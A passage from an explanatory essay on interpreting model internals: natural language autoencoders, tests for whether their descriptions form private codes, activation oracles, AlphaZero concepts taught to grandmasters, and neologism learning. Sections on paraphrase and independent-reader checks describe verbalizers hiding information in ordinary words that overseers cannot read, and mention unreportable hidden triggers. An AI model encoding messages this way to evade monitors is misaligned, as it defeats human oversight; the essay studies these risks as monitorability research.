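| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
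| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final fraction of variance explained | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods rebuilt the states almost as well as the ordinary one, though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Training to reduce the rebuilding error also made the ordinary autoencoder less truthful. An autoencoder can therefore score well on rebuilding with almost any proportion of true claims.

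One explanation is that a few true fragments carry most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when Claude wrote nonsense, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each guess, which concerns the end of the text, it still reached 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode, which would make them a private code. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

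It also used a small model, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produces far more true claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during Anthropic's training runs, so the decline from 21% to 7.6% may not occur in larger models. Still, the Opus autoencoder explained less of the variance, at 0.61, than the Qwen autoencoder that produced almost no true claims.

### Paraphrases and independent readers

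If the pair communicates through particular words or phrasing, rewriting the description should destroy the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the Claude descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Dingeto ran a similar check on the released Qwen autoencoder:

| Change to the description | Share of the score kept |
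|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide grammatical words such as "the" | 85% |
| Substitute synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the words that carry the content | 4% |

Shuffling does a lot of damage, but it also destroys the ordinary meaning of a sentence, so it isn't evidence of a code.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a model from outside the pair rewrite the descriptions. A typical rewrite moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1% as far as swapping in the description of a different conversation would. However, the outside model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may share habits with the pair. About 5% of the rewrites caused much more damage, and reading them didn't reveal why.

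Paraphrasing can detect a code that depends on wording, but not one that depends on false content. If the verbalizer falsely writes "the text is about a teapot," a French translation still mentions a teapot. To detect a code of the second kind, researchers need a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer.

Dingeto has run this check, but only on small models trained on synthetic stories whose facts were known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, and replacing either false word made the reconstruction worse. Private codes like this one, in which ordinary words take on meanings shared only by the describer and the reconstructor, developed in all five standard runs. With the original reconstructor, 53 to 89% of the claims in the coded parts of the descriptions affected the result. With an independent reconstructor,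 the share fell to between 8 and 23%, while true claims kept their influence.

The released Qwen autoencoder seems to work differently. When Dingeto changed the specific claims in its text one at a time, only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive, but if individual false details carried a code, changing them should have disrupted the reconstruction more often. Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction depends on the gist of the text.

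Denamganaï found the same insensitivity by comparing true descriptions with false ones. The correct description of a conversation beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat a version with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time (chance is 50%). On average, a false claim in nearly the same words increased the rebuilding error less than a true paraphrase did. For the same reason, leaving one small novel feature out of a description would probably increase the error very little.

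These comparisons used the reconstructor to judge which description was better, because Denamganaï considered human readers impractical at that scale. But nameability depends on what people understand, so the most informative independent reader would be a person who uses the description to predict what the model will do next.

### The part that doesn't come back

Scores of 0.6 to 0.8 leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained, but that share doesn't measure how much of a state is novel. It was 60 to 70% after the warm start and shrank with further training, although the model under study never changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so some of the remaining variance probably reflects incomplete training. The description also has a length limit, and the reconstructor makes mistakes even when the text is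 adequate.

Descriptions can also lose familiar content. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, they became better at revealing a book's historical period and the techniques Qwen might be using on mathematics problems during the first 100 training steps. They then got worse at both, while reconstruction kept improving. Training apparently replaced this information with details more useful for rebuilding the vector.

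A model may also be unable to put into words something that people could easily name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that changes its behavior when a hidden trigger appears. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase, but the model may not be able to report it, even if researchers can detect it with other tools.

The unexplained share also isn't an upper limit on novelty, because a novel feature could be in the part the autoencoder does rebuild. The reconstructor could supply the feature itself, as the detective's assistant does, or the description could contain it in a hidden code.

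### Reading latent thoughts

All of these autoencoders describe states that a model computes while processing ordinary text. No one appears to have published an attempt to train one on latent thoughts. The nearest experiment is *Cocoracle*, a small project that used an activation oracle, a related tool that answers questions about a state instead of describing it freely. Its developer, syvb, trained GPT-2 to do arithmetic with Coconut's latent thoughts, then fine-tuned the same model to answer questions about its own hidden states. The oracle's answers did not show a deeper understanding of the reasoning process.

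Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know, so it is poorly suited to finding a concept that nobody has thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by ten percentage points. The oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up answers based on cues in the question.

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested natural language autoencoders on unwritten reasoning in ordinary models. Open models had to answer about 900 competition problems without writing out any steps. The test checked whether a description of the state just before the answer mentioned a sensible method and intermediate results. The paper's conclusion was "possibly, but definitely not reliably". The reconstructions may also be too imprecise to track the small differences between states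 that matter in such reasoning.

Latent thoughts would probably be harder to translate. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, note that it is unclear how well the method works outside the setting it was trained for. They tested it on fine-tuned models that concealed a secret word. Given the difference between a fine-tuned model's states and the original's, the verbalizer recovered the word for most of the models. But those models still reasoned from one written token to the next.

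The warm start is another obstacle, because Claude makes its guesses from the text that comes before a state, and there is no text between one latent thought and the next. Researchers could use the written steps of a solution instead. SIM-CoT, a training method described in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), already uses a decoder to align each latent thought with a written step. But using these steps for the warm start would teach the verbalizer to describe every latent thought as a human step, even if the thought contained something else. The reconstructor would be a copy of the latent reasoning model, so it would share any new concepts the model had learned and could fill them in even if the description didn't mention them.

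## Concepts that people had to be taught by a machine

Researchers may call part of a model's computation alien when they can't translate it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, which studies a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the center. The probes were up to about 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18.

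The late layers may discard information that is no longer useful once the network is close to choosing a move. The probes can also miss concepts that are present. One of the three types read the activations at every position in the input, so it had plenty of information, yet it scored lowest in every comparison. That looks more like a shortage of training data than an absence of human concepts. Even if the human concepts had disappeared from the late layers, this wouldn't show what had replaced them.

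A more convincing test would be to extract a candidate concept, show that experts lack it, and then teach it to them. The best-known attempt is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023).

### Good plans and bad plans

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its network had nevertheless developed representations that corresponded closely to many human concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for representations that did not correspond to human concepts.

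AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations. From a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ its activations after *t* moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for a vector *v* that separates the two lines at every step:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

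The researchers minimized the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, which pushes most of them to zero. A working version needs a margin in the inequality, or a vector of zeros would satisfy it. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also used rejected lines that branched off later to narrow the choice of *v*.

They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favors concepts that the program learned late in training. They then filtered the candidate concepts in two ways.

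The researchers first filtered the vectors by teachability. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

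The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basis directions, $u_i$, from each. They then compared how well *k* directions from each set could rebuild the candidate:

$$N_k(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

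A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games did better. The researchers kept a candidate only if the score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

This filter compares only the moves played in games, which are an incomplete record of what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get to play it, and the record of a game leaves out every plan the players considered and rejected. A candidate also passes if human games represent it only slightly less well than AlphaZero's games do. The overall difference between the two sets was modest: in one of the two layers the researchers used, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. Passing the filter makes a concept more likely to be new, but most of the evidence that it is new has to come from the people.

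### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. In the first phase, they looked for the best move without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name for a concept or learned which puzzles shared one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

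| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. The number of solved puzzles can only change by whole numbers, and with eight rises, two falls and three ties, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the result is much less secure than it looks. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

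Schut and colleagues describe no control group. The players may have improved because they had practiced this kind of puzzle, because the second set happened to be easier, or because they had learned to expect strange moves. The paper raises this last possibility and replies that players at this level already search routinely for unobvious ideas. That may be so, but it would have been easy to check. Schut and colleagues could have given other grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, which they had already compared with the concept's examples when teaching the student network. And since each player studied different concepts, they could have tested each one on the concepts taught to the others. If the players had improved just as much on those, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not a particular concept.

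The new puzzles rule out memorized positions, but it is harder to tell whether the players grasped a concept or only learned the type of move that tends to go with it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice loses. A player who had only learned to try odd-looking bishop moves would also solve this puzzle. Asking players to find positions where the idea fails would test understanding better.

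### Would a sentence have been enough?

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so a surprising combination of familiar ideas qualifies. They describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They warn that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common.

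The study had no second group of players who were given that sentence instead of the puzzles, so it can't show whether the concept could have been put into words all along or whether people could learn it only from examples.

Later work on another chess engine, Stockfish, shows how hard it is to put an engine's preferences into words. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models explain why Stockfish preferred one move to another. Each explanation had to be a yes-or-no property of a position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". A good property should hold in positions where the advantage persists but not in similar positions where it has gone. They scored each property by its lowest accuracy on three groups of unseen positions. The model Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly, and 29.6% when it first built a library of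 properties and tested them on 200,000 positions.

A good part of the failure seems to come from choosing the wrong description when a better one was available, rather than from Stockfish's reasons having no short description. When Press and Golubev picked the best property for each position from the selections of all eight models they tested, the average rose to 66.0%. Some of that rise is luck, since they chose the properties after seeing the results.

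### Learning from a machine without a new concept

A much larger experiment had the control group that the chess study lacked. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of linked nodes. Taking the best reward at each step earned up to 2,000 points. Accepting three early losses of 50 gave access to links worth 400 each and raised the maximum to 2,650. A simple learning program discovered this strategy within minutes of training.

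The participants formed 30 groups of five "generations", and after the first generation, each person learned by watching a player from the previous one. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Among the 600 people in the groups without machines, one discovered the better strategy and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 groups with machines, and in nine of those groups it survived in every later generation, which had no machines. Every network was new to the players, so they couldn't have succeeded by copying moves. In each generation, about 30 to 50% of the players also described the strategy in writing.

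This is strong evidence that people can learn from a machine what they almost never discover by themselves. But the strategy they learned can be stated in a short phrase, "accept losses now to reach bigger rewards later", which anyone who has paid for a training course understands. The participants already had this idea and needed a machine to show them when to apply it. The same could be true of some or all of what the grandmasters learned.

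Professional Go provides decades of data but no control group. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in tournament games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016, bringing human play closer to that of neural engines. However, it had been rising since about 2008, when the available programs were far weaker. The increase is also consistent with players becoming more willing to leave several fights unresolved, which takes nerve and practice but no new concept.

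### A new word for the model

The grandmasters learned from puzzles, so nobody had to put AlphaZero's concepts into words. The researchers behind the argument for new vocabulary have tried a different approach, in which they give a language model a new word for a concept and ask it what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, call this neologism learning. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model:

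1. They added a word to the vocabulary and gave it the embedding of an existing word unrelated to the concept.
2. They collected questions that ended with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and paired them with answers that had a chosen property, such as flattery. Training on 2,100 such examples adjusted the new word's embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged.
3. They asked Gemma what the word meant. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed its replies to twelve questions into one description. In a separate test, they asked Gemma for synonyms.
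4. They removed the new word from the prompt, put the description or a synonym in its place, and measured whether the answers still had the property.

The last step is a substitution test. If *b* is the score of Gemma's ordinary answers, *c* the score of the training examples and *x* the score after the substitution, the result is the share of the gap that the substitute closes:

$$S = \frac{x - b}{c - b}$$

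| Property of the answers | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For most properties, a paragraph of English written by Gemma did nearly as well as the trained vector, even though nobody had told Gemma what the word was for. For example, it described incorrect answers as "like a digital shrug". But all seven properties already had English names, so the result can't show how well a model would describe a concept that has no English name.

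A high score doesn't guarantee that the description is right, either. The description for incorrect answers scored 127%, more than the training examples did. It called for random words, strings of characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. Such answers are incorrect, but talking nonsense is a different concept from giving a wrong answer, and a score for incorrectness can't distinguish the two. Gemini might also have inferred some of the properties from Gemma's replies, which could display a property as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

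### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early version of the experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request cut replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that explicitly asking for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" was in a way the better description.

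Some of the odd synonyms seem to come, at least in part, from the words whose embeddings the researchers started with. The word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical".

That doesn't explain why "lack" works on a second model. But the concept behind it is brevity, which people have long had, and only this use of the word is foreign. The researchers' view that people would not understand it is also only an impression. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and keep it short, which would be easy to test. Machine-only synonyms are still a problem for anyone reading a latent state as a list of words. If "lack" appeared near the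 top of such a list, a reader would probably think of absence and miss that the model was going to answer briefly.

The researchers also trained a word for a less human concept, answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can understand that definition, but they can't apply it by reading the two answers, just as they can't apply "neuron 1383 fires" by reading a text. With the new word, 66.7% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28.1% when Gemma was given five examples in its prompt instead. This would have been the most interesting word to ask Gemma about, but the substitution scores cover only the seven simpler properties.

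### What an unlearnable concept would look like

If the grandmasters really learned a new concept, it was one that people had lacked but were able to learn. The search also favored learnable concepts, because a candidate reached the grandmasters only if another network could learn it from examples. The rejected 97.6% of candidates aren't necessarily unlearnable concepts, since many may have been noise.

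The grandmasters made no progress on five of the 13 concepts. Better teaching might have helped, since they had seen only four worked examples of each concept and had limited time. Kim and colleagues imagine a language model that plays like AlphaZero and tutors a player in conversation, choosing each puzzle to address what the player has just misunderstood.

A good case that people can't learn a concept would need several results together. Changing the feature that represents the concept would have to change what the model does. A second model would have to learn the feature from the same examples that people get, to show that those examples contain enough information. People would then have to remain at chance on new examples after long practice with different teachers, but succeed in learning a familiar concept that the second model had found equally hard. Even these results would only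 put an upper limit on how well people had learned the concept. Someone who gets 100 of 200 yes-or-no questions right has a true accuracy between about 43% and 57%, so the test could miss a slight grasp of it.

People can also fail to learn things that involve no unfamiliar concepts. In pilot versions of their experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues tried strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. Participants couldn't learn them or pass them on, although each move was easy to understand. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a machine discovery that people can't learn, because it has not yet given scientists new intuitions. AlphaFold may depend on concepts that people can't grasp, or on too much ordinary detail for anyone to hold in mind.

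A familiar concept can also seem new when it is expressed in a code people can't read. Hewitt and colleagues mention research in which strings of numbers that mean nothing to people passed a concept from one model to another of the same family. A person might never decode those strings, even if the concept they carry is an everyday one.

### Nobody has tried this with latent thoughts

Neither AlphaZero nor Gemma reasons in latent thoughts. AlphaZero's vectors come from a network that evaluates a chessboard, and its longer reasoning is a search through legal moves that anyone can replay. Gemma's new word is closer in form to a latent thought, because it is a trained vector that enters the model where a word's embedding would go. But the vector is the same every time, and the researchers chose its intended meaning in advance. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) trains the model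 to write its new word as well as read it, but the vector is still fixed and its intended meaning is still chosen in advance. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have taken a concept from a latent thought and taught it to people.

Researchers could apply much of the AlphaZero method to latent reasoning models. They could replace the preferred and rejected lines of play with latent thoughts that led to right and wrong answers, and use an earlier version of the model as the student. To filter for novelty, they could compare the candidate concepts with the states the model computes while reading human-written solutions. They would also need a latent reasoning model that people could learn from, and most of those in published experiments are small and still get many school arithmetic problems wrong.
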